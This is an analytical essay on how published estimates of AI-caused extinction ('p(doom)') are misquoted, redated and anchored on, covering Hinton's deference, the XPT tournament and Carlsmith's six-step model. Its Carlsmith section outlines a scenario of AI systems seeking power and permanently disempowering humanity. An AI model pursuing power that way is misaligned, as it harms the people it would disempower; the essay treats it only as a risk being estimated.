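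Other headlines left out or changed part of the estimate. CNBC's, preserved in a Live Terminal repost titled *Experts weigh in as researcher says AI has more than 10% chance*, gave no deadline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the ten years but changed "more than 10%" to 10%. News Radio 690 KTSM's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), tagged "ai-assisted", replaced the decade with "soon", though its summary gave the full figure. Scribner opened with researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance", which could mean any probability above 0%. Briefly's *Shut It Down* attributed the estimate to a former Anthropic employee, but Hubinger still worked there; it was Coxon who had left.

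The deadline changed a week later in a critical article by Shendruk. She quotes Hubinger's post word for word, but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. She may have confused Hubinger's deadline with Coxon's, or read "the next decade" as the rest of this decade.

If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would amount to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger doesn't think the risk is constant, so these numbers are only a guide, but the new deadline roughly doubles his estimate. The wrong date doesn't affect Shendruk's argument that p(doom) figures have no data behind them, but it does leave readers with the wrong number.

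### A discount rate becomes a forecast

One of the most quoted figures for human extinction began as an economist's assumption. The Stern Review, which Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, compared the cost of cutting emissions now with the harm that climate change would do to people later. Economists usually give less weight to benefits the further off they are. Stern thought it wrong to value people less merely because they will be born later, except to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before then. The calculation needed a yearly figure for that chance, and the Review assumed 0.1%.

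A yearly risk of 0.1% leaves a 99.9% chance of surviving each year. Over a century, the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

Stern's team did no research into how humanity might die out. They compounded the 0.1% annual rate themselves and remarked that the result, a risk of nearly one in ten per century, seemed high given how long the species had lasted. An annual rate of 0.01%, or about 1% a century, would have been no less well founded. Economists such as William Nordhaus criticized the 0.1% as too low, but they were arguing about how much weight to give the future and did not dispute Stern's odds of extinction.

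In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation and the Global Priorities Project, two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, published a report that presented the 0.1% as the Review's suggestion for the yearly chance of extinction. They wrote that, if the figure was correct, a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The Atlantic repeated the comparison, although it depended on a figure that nobody had estimated.

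The Stern figure of 9.5% a century covers extinction from any cause, so it isn't a p(doom). But it is close to Toby Ord's one in ten for AI, and a reader collecting such numbers could easily mistake it for independent support from a government review.

### Several kinds of doom share a column

On May 3, 2023, two news outlets reported very different estimates of AI risk from Paul Christiano. Bove (2023) reported a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over and leaves many or most humans dead. The Independent's headline gave a 50% chance that AI "ends in 'doom'". It also called Christiano the creator of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released well after he had left the company.

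Both numbers were his. A week earlier he had published a post called *My views on "doom"* to separate questions that people kept treating as one. The 50% was his estimate of the chance of an irreversibly bad future by any route. He gave AI takeover and extinction about 20% each, with some overlap between the two.

Public lists mostly kept Christiano's 50%. One crowd-edited online table, which had 39 people in it by late 2026, enters 50% in the p(doom) column and explains the rest in a footnote, which is lost if someone copies only the column. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner make roughly this omission in their paper *The Economics of p(doom)*. They explain that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, then put Christiano at about 50%, more than twice his figure for extinction. They also give Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by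 2100, although an earlier footnote in the paper quotes his broader definition of existential risk.

Journalists also group famous people's estimates that may not measure the same thing. After accurately reporting Hubinger's estimate, Axios said influential figures had echoed his position for years. It cited Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many outcomes besides extinction. Axios gave no timeframe for Hinton's figure, but *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave one of three decades. All four men think the danger is serious, but readers can't tell from such a list whether they agree on its size.

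### Old remarks gain new dates

The same crowd-edited table lists a p(doom) of 5–50% for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and dates it May 23, 2025. The figure comes from a May 2011 written interview on LessWrong. The 2025 date is when an editor looked the page up.

In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg about the chance of human extinction from badly made AI. Legg took the question to be about the first year or so after AI reaches human level. He answered that it might be 5% or might be 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good assessment. The table presented the two figures as the ends of a range, although he had given them to show how little he knew. By April 2026, the range had appeared in a footnote in *The Economics of p(doom)*, in the present tense and with Legg's current job title. The footnote doesn't indicate that the remark was 15 years old or that the best AI systems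 at the time could not hold a conversation.

Amodei's entry has a smaller error of this kind. The table gives 10–25% and dates it to September 2025, citing an interview in which Amodei gave 25%. The range comes from a 2023 podcast. Because the table combines the 2023 range with the 2025 date, readers can't see that Amodei may have become more worried between the two interviews.

The table lists 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In the 2022 post it cites, he was discussing what might happen if somebody developed transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone "highly confident that AI takeover would or would not happen", by which he meant people with odds under 10% or over 90%. This remark is about how sure other people should be, and is consistent with Karnofsky's own estimate being 15% or 80%.

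Yann LeCun's entry in the table comes from his statement that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put this at less than 0.01%, and the table then did the same. The figure is consistent with his statement but arbitrary, because common estimates of the asteroid risk are around one in a million per century, a hundred times lower than 0.01%. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists "<0.01%" in its own table, but its text describes LeCun's guess as "a confident 0%". According to Scribner, LeCun's recent position is that any estimate is a wild guess.

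Lists of p(doom) figures also leave out deadlines. In March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* quotes Musk as answering "20% likely, maybe 10%" and, when Cruz asked about the timeframe, saying five to ten years. The crowd-edited table has Musk at about 10–20%, without a date or deadline. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is a yearly risk of about 1%, and 20% over five years is more than 4%. A reader who assumed the listed figure covered a century would put the yearly risk at 0.1–0.2%.

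### Lists become data

Figures from lists have also found their way into economics. Growiec and Prettner break the risk down into four probabilities. The first, *p*₁, is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within the chosen period. Then *p*₂ is the chance that it takes over the main decisions in society, and *p*₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. If its goals are good at first, *p*₄ is the chance that it can't correct them when they later turn out to be flawed. There are thus two ways to reach disaster, and

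p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

As the economists knew of no expert estimates for the four parts, they worked backwards. They took well-known p(doom) figures from PauseAI's list and chose values that come out close to them:

| Person on the list | Listed figure | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% |
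| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |

The near matches in the last column are not evidence for the model or for the experts' figures, because Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs to produce them. Many combinations of four inputs can match almost any single figure. Bengio's row sets all four inputs to 50%, but Bengio explained his 20% by a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Growiec and Prettner state that the four values are illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people named.

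Growiec and Prettner's main results don't depend on the list either. They decline to predict p(doom) and instead ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster growth, and how much the planner should pay to remove that risk. They find that even a small risk justifies large spending on safety.

The table may mislead people who cite it. It gives Hinton 50%, which is closer to his independent impression than to the 10–20% he usually gives. Anyone who wants a high number for Hinton can now cite an economics journal, though the journal's source was a campaign group's web page. A journalist or economist who checks the number against both may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

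### Sceptics make the same mistakes

People who think p(doom) figures are worthless have less reason to quote them carefully, and Shendruk's "by 2030" isn't the only error. A sceptical blog post about how much estimates vary cited a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records on short-run questions). According to the post, when the question asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 was one in 30 million. That was the median for extinction by AI, and the median for all causes was one in 15 million.

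The mistake makes the public look half as worried as it was. It hardly affects the blogger's point, which was that the median had been 5% when the survey asked for a percentage. The correct figure is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and the wrong one is 1.5 million times smaller.

### Which way the changes push the numbers

The table shows the effect of each change on how large the risk seems, and on how far people seem to agree about it.

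| Change | Example | Apparent risk | Apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question stands for a whole survey | "Half of AI researchers" | Higher | Higher |
| A median becomes the view of a majority | Semafor's 5% | Lower | Higher |
| A deadline moves closer | Hubinger, "by 2030" | Higher | Little effect |
| A short deadline disappears | Musk's 10–20% | Lower | Higher |
| "More than 10%" becomes 10% | Maxwell's headline | Lower | Higher |
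| An assumption becomes an estimate | The Stern Review's 0.1% a year | Higher | Higher |
| A bad future counts as extinction | Christiano's 50% | Higher | Lower |
| An old figure gains a new date | Legg's 5–50% | Little effect | Higher |
| A remark about confidence becomes an estimate | Karnofsky's 10–90% | Unclear | Higher |
| A comparison becomes zero | LeCun's 0% | Lower | Lower |
| One cause stands for all causes | The XPT public figure | Lower | Little effect |

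Some changes raise the apparent risk and others lower it. These are cases that somebody noticed, often because they disliked the claim, so counting the rows would not show which is more common. Repetition more consistently makes the estimates seem to agree, because they differ in their events, deadlines and conditions as well as their numbers, and those details get dropped. Christiano is an exception, since his 20% for extinction would have been close to the other famous figures, while the 50% in the lists is far from them.

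A percentage quoted on its own can hide how much two people disagree. A list that drops the "more than" from Hubinger's "more than 10%" would show the same figure for him as for Ord, who put the risk from unaligned AI at 10%. But Hubinger was speaking of extinction within ten years, and Ord of a broader set of outcomes over a century, so Hubinger's figure implies a yearly risk about ten times as high.

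## The view that later estimates are pulled towards published ones

People who repeatedly see the same few percentages may end up giving one of them as their own estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines this happening with a new worry such as mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. A "bigshot" in the field writes a report that puts the risk at 5%. A few other thinkers read it and, when later asked for their own estimates, anchor on the 5% or defer to the person who gave it. Everyone else sees all these smart people saying about 5% and, feeling less expert, gives a similar figure, so 5% becomes the moderate position. If the bigshot had said 0.1%, titotal suggests, that might have become the normal view instead.

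### Why these estimates would be easy to move

Nobody can check a p(doom) against a record of past cases, and even a long record would not help much. titotal illustrates this with terrorism, for which researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over about fifty years. The death tolls follow a power law, meaning that attacks become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity in the next fifty years. But titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven. A slight departure from the pattern could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so people estimating its risks have even less evidence of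 their own to weigh against a published number.

The possible answers also cover an enormous range. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania can be sure that it lies between ten thousand and a billion, but someone estimating the probability of extinction can't use common sense to rule out much between one in ten and one in a billion.

Forecasters don't find out when they are wrong, either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert predictions by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that this method is unsatisfactory for a prediction that everyone will die. The XPT's organisers had the same problem with their long-range questions. For dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, as the researcher Hadshar explains in a post written with the organisers. Participants gained nothing by moving their own forecasts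 towards the group's, but they had a reason to find out what others thought.

Only a few p(doom) figures are easy to remember. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander listed the figures of people worried about AI, and said he had trouble thinking of more people whom readers would know and who had publicly given a number. Anyone else trying to recall what experts think will probably come up with many of the same names.

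Finally, it can be embarrassing to give an estimate far from those numbers. titotal often sees people accuse others of overconfidence in discussions of existential risk, and very low estimates invite that charge. In 2021, David Thorstad put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. This seemed extreme to commenters on LessWrong, who were incredulous, but at least a tenth of the XPT's superforecasters gave a lower figure for extinction by 2100.

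Under these conditions, a published figure could have a large effect even if nobody repeated it exactly. Suppose a group of readers would each say 1% if left alone, but move halfway, measured in ratios, towards whatever figure they have read. If they have read 5%, they will say √(1% × 5%), or about 2.2%. If they have read 0.1%, they will say √(1% × 0.1%), or about 0.3%. The first answer is about seven times the second, although only the published figure differs.

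This explains how published figures could move later ones, but doesn't show that they did. The same article contains another explanation of why people say 5%. In titotal's example, Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. If many people reason like Ed, they will settle on 5% without having heard anyone else's answer, and their agreement will be only weak evidence that the figure is right.

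### Hinton's two numbers and Musk's agreement

Geoffrey Hinton has said openly that other people's opinions affect his estimate. In March 2023, when a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent". He added only that it was not inconceivable, according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. By June 2024 he had two estimates, his independent impression of more than 50% and the better-known 10–20%. In a recorded session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he said he avoided giving the higher number because other people thought the risk was lower, and that the 10–20% took into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

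This is open deference, and there was a lot of it. Suppose the people Hinton had in mind averaged 10%, and he reached 15% by taking a weighted average of their view and his own 50%. The weight *w* on his own view is then given by

50*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 15,

so *w* is one eighth. If his own figure was higher than 50%, the weight was smaller still.

Hinton's adjusted figure became the famous one. In December 2024, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported his 10–20% as the chance of extinction within three decades. In a BBC interview in 2026, he only called 10% "not unreasonable" and, as Harford reports, added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". That is a weak endorsement, since someone might say the same of 5% or 30%.

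At a conference in March 2024, Elon Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. He may have taken the number from Hinton, or he may have already had a similar one and cited Hinton to support it. Musk spoke three months before the METR session, and if he wanted to follow Hinton's own reasoning, he should have said more than 50%. His quoted answer to Ted Cruz a year later has the same two numbers and doesn't mention Hinton. A list that shows both men at 10–20% may therefore count the opinions of Hinton's acquaintances twice.

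Other people's opinions lowered Hinton's public estimate by at least 30 percentage points, whereas critics of p(doom) usually suspect that well-known estimates make people more worried.

### Fridman, Alexander and Buterin

In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman calls p(doom) a ridiculous concept, puts his own at about 10%, and immediately asks for Pichai's. This resembles an anchoring experiment, in which people hear a figure before they are asked for their own. Pichai didn't give a number. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic because people would work together to reduce the danger if it became serious. The transcript contains no sign that Fridman's figure influenced him.

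Fridman gave no source or calculation for his 10%, so it's also unclear where the figure came from. He mentioned it while asking a question, but the crowd-edited table of p(doom) figures now lists it as his estimate, where others can find it. The table cites this conversation.

Alexander's March 2023 list ran from 2% to more than 90% and included the researchers' 5–10%. He followed it with his own figure, about 33%, and said that he went back and forth more than he could justify. He repeated the 33% that July in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, again alongside other people's estimates. This shows only that he knew the other figures before he published his own. He clearly didn't copy the researchers, whose numbers were less than a third of his. The list could still have influenced him more subtly, by making 33% look moderate when it would look extreme beside the superforecasters'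 estimates.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quoted the researchers' 5–10% in a November 2023 essay and compared it to a person's chance of dying from something like an injury rather than a disease. In August 2025 he gave his own p(doom) as 12%. The figures are close, but he gave the second nearly two years later, and it is above the range he had quoted. Here too, the evidence establishes only the order of the figures, not that the first influenced the second.

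Open borrowing of published estimates is easier to find where a writer needs a probability for a calculation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster research against the danger that it will make biological catastrophes more likely. It adopts the XPT's forecasts as the "gold standard" for that danger, but warns that they may be wrong and that the experts and superforecasters disagreed. Unlike with Fridman's 10%, readers can see where these numbers came from and replace them if better ones appear.

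### A prize for changing the number

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, published its own probabilities about AI and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change them substantially. Its staff estimated a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any work a person can, by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. They also estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and as a result go extinct or lose much of its potential. To win a main prize on that question, an entrant had to persuade them to lower that estimate below 7% or raise it above 35%.

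Hadshar converts these figures into a single risk by 2070, assuming that the chance of AGI rises in a straight line between 2043 and 2100. The chance of AGI by 2070 is then

20% + 40% × 27/57 ≈ 39%,

and the risk is 0.39 × 15%, or about 5.8%.

That is very close to the 5% that Carlsmith had reached a year earlier, but the two estimates have different parts, which makes copying less likely than the totals alone might suggest. Carlsmith gave advanced AI a 65% chance of becoming possible by 2070, and the probabilities he gave the remaining five steps multiply to about 8%. The fund's staff thought the technology was less likely to arrive in time and more dangerous if it did. These differences nearly cancel out, which is why the totals are so close.

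The contest made the fund's 15% a starting point for other people's arguments. Someone who argued for a nearby figure, such as 12%, could not win a main prize. Someone who argued for a very different figure could, which ought to work against copying. The fund collapsed two months later, along with Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, so neither incentive had long to operate. The contest shows that an organisation published a reference point, but not that anyone adopted it.

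### The earlier estimates given to XPT participants

The XPT is better suited to looking for an effect, because its participants were given earlier estimates. In the discussion below Hadshar's post, a commenter pointed out that the background material on extinction by AI listed seven estimates: 5%, one in ten, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven were 5%, and the commenter asked whether it was a coincidence that the experts' final median was close to that figure.

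The organisers did supply earlier expert estimates where they existed, and a participant in the same discussion remembered seeing Toby Ord's and Carlsmith's. This participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected that many others saw Ord's 10% as the "doomer" opinion and did not want to seem "even crazier" by going above it. If so, the list kept some estimates down.

The results only partly fit the commenter's suspicion. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, which is lower than every single figure on the list except 0.05%. The superforecasters had the same material, and their median was 0.38%, about one-thirteenth of the most common figure. The commenter attributes this to superforecasters being better at resisting anchors. That may be true, but the two groups also differed in other ways. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism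 movement, where Ord's and Carlsmith's work is well known, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. To isolate the effect of the list, the organisers would have had to withhold it from some randomly chosen participants.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute responded to the concern that asking for percentages instead of odds had changed people's estimates. The employee argued that most of the experts already had considered views, which left less room for such effects. The same argument applies to the list, but published estimates could have influenced the experts earlier. For example, an expert who arrived with a settled 5% might have chosen that figure after reading Carlsmith.

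Some participants copied a method instead of a number. One recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's model with their own probabilities. This participant speculated that long chains of steps tend to produce answers around 5%, because people who can't picture a step clearly drift towards 50%. Six steps at 50% each multiply to 1.6%, and six at 65% each to 7.5%. People who enter middling probabilities will therefore get a low single-digit percentage or something close to it, whether or not they remember Carlsmith's result. In 2015, as titotal recounts, the statistician Nate Silver similarly gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican nomination contest. That implied about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump went on to win.

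The tournament also provides evidence against a strong pull. Participants spent months reading each other's forecasts and arguments, and the organisers paid them for persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten, the hope was that experts' and superforecasters' estimates would converge, but most did not. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with a smaller group of people who were either worried about AI or sceptical. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the two sides' forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and that neither side moved substantially towards the other.

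A defender of anchoring can reply that the pull is strongest when people form their first estimate, and that most of these participants had already formed theirs. Results from the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied fit this idea. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. But the audience heard an hour or more of arguments as well as other people's opinions, so the arguments rather than the opinions may have persuaded the newcomers.

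### What a handful of cases can establish

| Who | Earlier figures they knew | Own figure | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | Opinions of people he knows | Over 50%, adjusted to 10–20% | Open deference |
| Musk, 2024 | Hinton's 10–20% | 10–20% | Stated agreement, possibly deference |
| Pichai, 2025 | Fridman's 10% | None | Exposure only |
| Alexander, 2023 | A list from 2% to over 90% | 33% | Sequence only |
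| Buterin, 2025 | The researchers' 5–10% | 12% | Sequence only |
| Future Fund, 2022 | Not stated | 15% if AGI arrives by 2070 | A published reference point |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Seven estimates, four of them 5% | Median of 3% | Sequence, with anchoring suspected |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | The same seven | Median of 0.38% | Sequence, with little sign of a pull |

The main objection to this evidence is that people notice such cases because the numbers match. Nobody collects interviews in which someone hears 10% and then says 2%, or reads a survey and ignores it, so there is no way to work out what share of estimators copy. Matches are also bound to be common even if nobody copies. Suppose people who have never seen a p(doom) choose at random among nine convenient answers: 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 33 and 50%. Four of the nine are between 5% and 20%, so 44% of these people would seem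 to have copied a famous figure.

On the other hand, the lack of a clear case of anchoring in the table isn't evidence that anchoring is rare. Hinton could report his deference because it was deliberate, but people who anchor usually don't know they are doing it, so they won't mention it in a transcript. Only experiments that vary the number people see can measure the effect.

The cases show that at least one of the most quoted figures, Hinton's 10–20%, is largely a summary of other people's opinions. Whether or not he was right to defer, his figure shouldn't be counted as an independent judgement alongside those of the people he deferred to, and Musk's figure adds little to Hinton's.

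Copying is a much less plausible explanation for the researchers' 5%. When AI Impacts first got that median in 2016, Ord and Carlsmith had not published their estimates, and hardly anyone outside a few online forums used the term p(doom). The 2008 Oxford conference had also produced a 5% estimate, but few of the 352 machine learning researchers who answered are likely to have heard of it. Later respondents could have seen the first survey's result in the news, but the first group must have got its 5% some other way, perhaps from shared evidence or by reasoning as Ed did.

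## The view that agreement reflects shared evidence and reasonable deference

People who estimate the risk from AI share much of their evidence, so their estimates can agree without anyone copying, just as two radiologists often reach the same diagnosis from the same X-ray. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio recalls expecting superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, until ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded him that it was 5 to 20 years away. Millions of other people tried the same two systems, and those who drew a similar conclusion would have become more worried at about the same time, whether or not they knew his opinion.

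If the familiar figures come from shared evidence, at least some people should be able to explain how they got from that evidence to a number, and a few have.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, contains the most detailed public calculation. It covers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power in unintended ways and permanently disempower almost everyone by 2070. The last column below multiplies Carlsmith's probabilities to give the chance that everything up to that row comes true.

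| Step | Probability | Why it might not happen | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% | Progress could be too slow | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Specialised tools might do the same work | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | Tests may expose the unsafe ones, and researchers have decades to improve them | 20.8% |
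| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Early accidents may make people careful | 13.5% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may contain the damage | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future run by AI might still be good | 5.1% |

Most of Carlsmith's report concerns the middle four of his six steps. The 65% for the first step is his own forecast, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and he encourages readers who disagree to substitute theirs. He admits he thought little about the 95% for the last step.

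Carlsmith's May 2022 note raising his estimate above 10% gives only the new total, but small changes to the inputs would be enough to double the original result. Inputs of 74%, 91%, 46%, 74%, 46% and 95% give 10%, and each is at most 11 percentage points above the original. He knew the estimate was unstable, because when he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

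### How the number of steps affects the answer

Carlsmith also warns that the result may depend on how many steps the argument has. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the final estimate. Someone who never goes above 90% would more than halve the estimate by adding seven practically certain steps, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48.

Two other problems make the answer too low. First, people find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier steps had come true. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, many of their reasons for optimism would have failed, and they may not allow for that when they estimate the next step. Second, a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even though there was no strong incentive to build it. Carlsmith therefore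 treats his product as a lower bound for this kind of disaster and would add a percentage point or two.

As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps and got

65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 4.6%,

which he rounds to 5%. This is reassuring only up to a point. He had tried to keep his probabilities consistent between the two versions, and he says he was used to thinking in terms of the six steps. Giving each version to a different group of people would be a better test. Using fewer steps has its own danger, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

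In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to go through the same six steps. Their combined answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but their combined estimate for the whole argument was 1%. The two figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the typical answers to six questions need not multiply to the typical estimate for the whole argument. Someone quoting the group could therefore report either 0.2% or 1%, depending on how they summarise its answers.

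Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, considers why models like Carlsmith's produce lower estimates than other methods. These models may be biased, or the disaster may really require several things to happen, in which case the lower estimate is better. Sempere thinks the principled response is to give each explanation some weight, and leans towards the second. He also describes feeling social pressure to accept that the models are biased. If others feel it too, they could reach similar numbers because their friends approve of the same method, without copying anyone's estimate.

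### Bengio's 20% and the problem of tuning

Bengio has published a shorter recipe, which assumes that society makes no relevant changes to regulation. It uses four probabilities:

- *A* is the chance that within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford.
- *B* is the chance that someone then deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- *C* is the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
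- *D* is the chance that existing defences prevent a catastrophe if either of those things happens.

The risk is then

*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two dangerous things happens, if they are independent. Bengio invites readers to supply their own values.

His 20% fits this pattern. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance of a large-scale attack on humanity after that. These multiply to more than 25%, so 20% allows for some chance that defences work. To give 20%, defences must fail about 73% of the time if the chance of an attack is 55%, or half the time if it is 80%.

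Someone with no opinion on any of Bengio's four probabilities could set them all to 50% and get 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%, which is close to one of the famous figures. Setting every probability in Carlsmith's method to 50% gives only 1.6%.

These recipes also make it easy to adjust the inputs until they produce a familiar answer. Someone might multiply their first guesses, get 0.3%, decide that is too low, and raise a few inputs. This can be reasonable, because an absurd result is a good reason to suspect an input. But if 0.3% looks absurd only because everyone else says 5% or 10%, the new result will depend on their estimates while appearing to support them independently.

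Carlsmith's 5% is not independent of his colleagues' figures. His report cites Ord's book, and he thanks Katja Grace, who ran the surveys with the 5% median, for comments on earlier stages. He also thanks Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all of whom have published estimates. These connections don't establish that he tuned anything to match those figures, and he gives reasons for his inputs that readers can examine and reject.

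The reviews of his report are better evidence about tuning. Twelve of the people Open Philanthropy asked to comment on it gave overall estimates of the probability of the same disaster by 2070. The estimates ranged from David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Only two were between 5% and 20%. The reviewers had just read a long argument for 5% and evidently still felt free to give very different answers, so using the six-step model doesn't force people towards a familiar total.

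Carlsmith's influence is easier to see in the individual steps. Of the eleven reviewers who gave a probability for strong incentives, four said exactly 80%, as he had. One reviewer used Carlsmith's figures for three consecutive steps but reached a total of 0.5% because of lower probabilities for the other three. A total that looks independent can therefore include some of his estimates. The reviewers may have adopted his numbers where they had no objection, which would be sensible deference, or the numbers may have anchored them.

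Many published figures have even less support than this. According to Axios, people in AI labs can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Like Ed's 5% for the supervolcano, such figures can agree without being much evidence of how large the risk is.

### Why another person's estimate is evidence

Most people will never work through six conditional probabilities, but they could still form a reasonable estimate by asking what better-informed people think. Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, gives the example of having ten hours to decide whether some application of nanotechnology is viable. It would be foolish to spend that time learning chemistry from scratch while ignoring everyone who had already studied the question.

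Deference can help even when the other person knows no more than you do. If two people's estimates are equally accurate on average and their errors are unrelated, one will often be too low when the other is too high, so averaging them partly cancels the errors. The average has half the expected squared error of either estimate. A less reliable person's estimate also deserves some weight. If their expected squared error is four times yours, the most accurate mixture is 80% your estimate and 20% theirs, which reduces your expected squared error by a fifth.

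Richardson, Davis and Keil note in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* that people often give their own judgement more weight, relative to other people's, than models of accurate learning recommend. Someone who raises their p(doom) from 1% to 4% after learning what specialists think may therefore be correcting a common mistake.

People's actions can be evidence as well as their words. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith notes that many people became more worried after the release of GPT-4. He thinks this makes sense if the system was better than they had expected, or if they got other unexpected evidence, such as concerned experts signing letters and quitting their jobs. An expert who resigns gives up a job, so a resignation is harder to dismiss than a number mentioned on a podcast.

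Another person's view is a reason to change an estimate only if it is unexpected. Someone who has already allowed for Geoffrey Hinton's worry has no reason to become more worried each time a headline repeats it. Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters is an example. Their 1% was far below his estimate, but he moved only a little towards it. Their arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was, so lowering his estimate again for that reason would have counted their disagreement twice.

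### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to do so with dignity, and readers had to decide how much weight to give his opinion. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that they shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has spent a great deal of time on the subject. Garfinkel does accept that newcomers should take the views of long-standing experts into account, and that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else.

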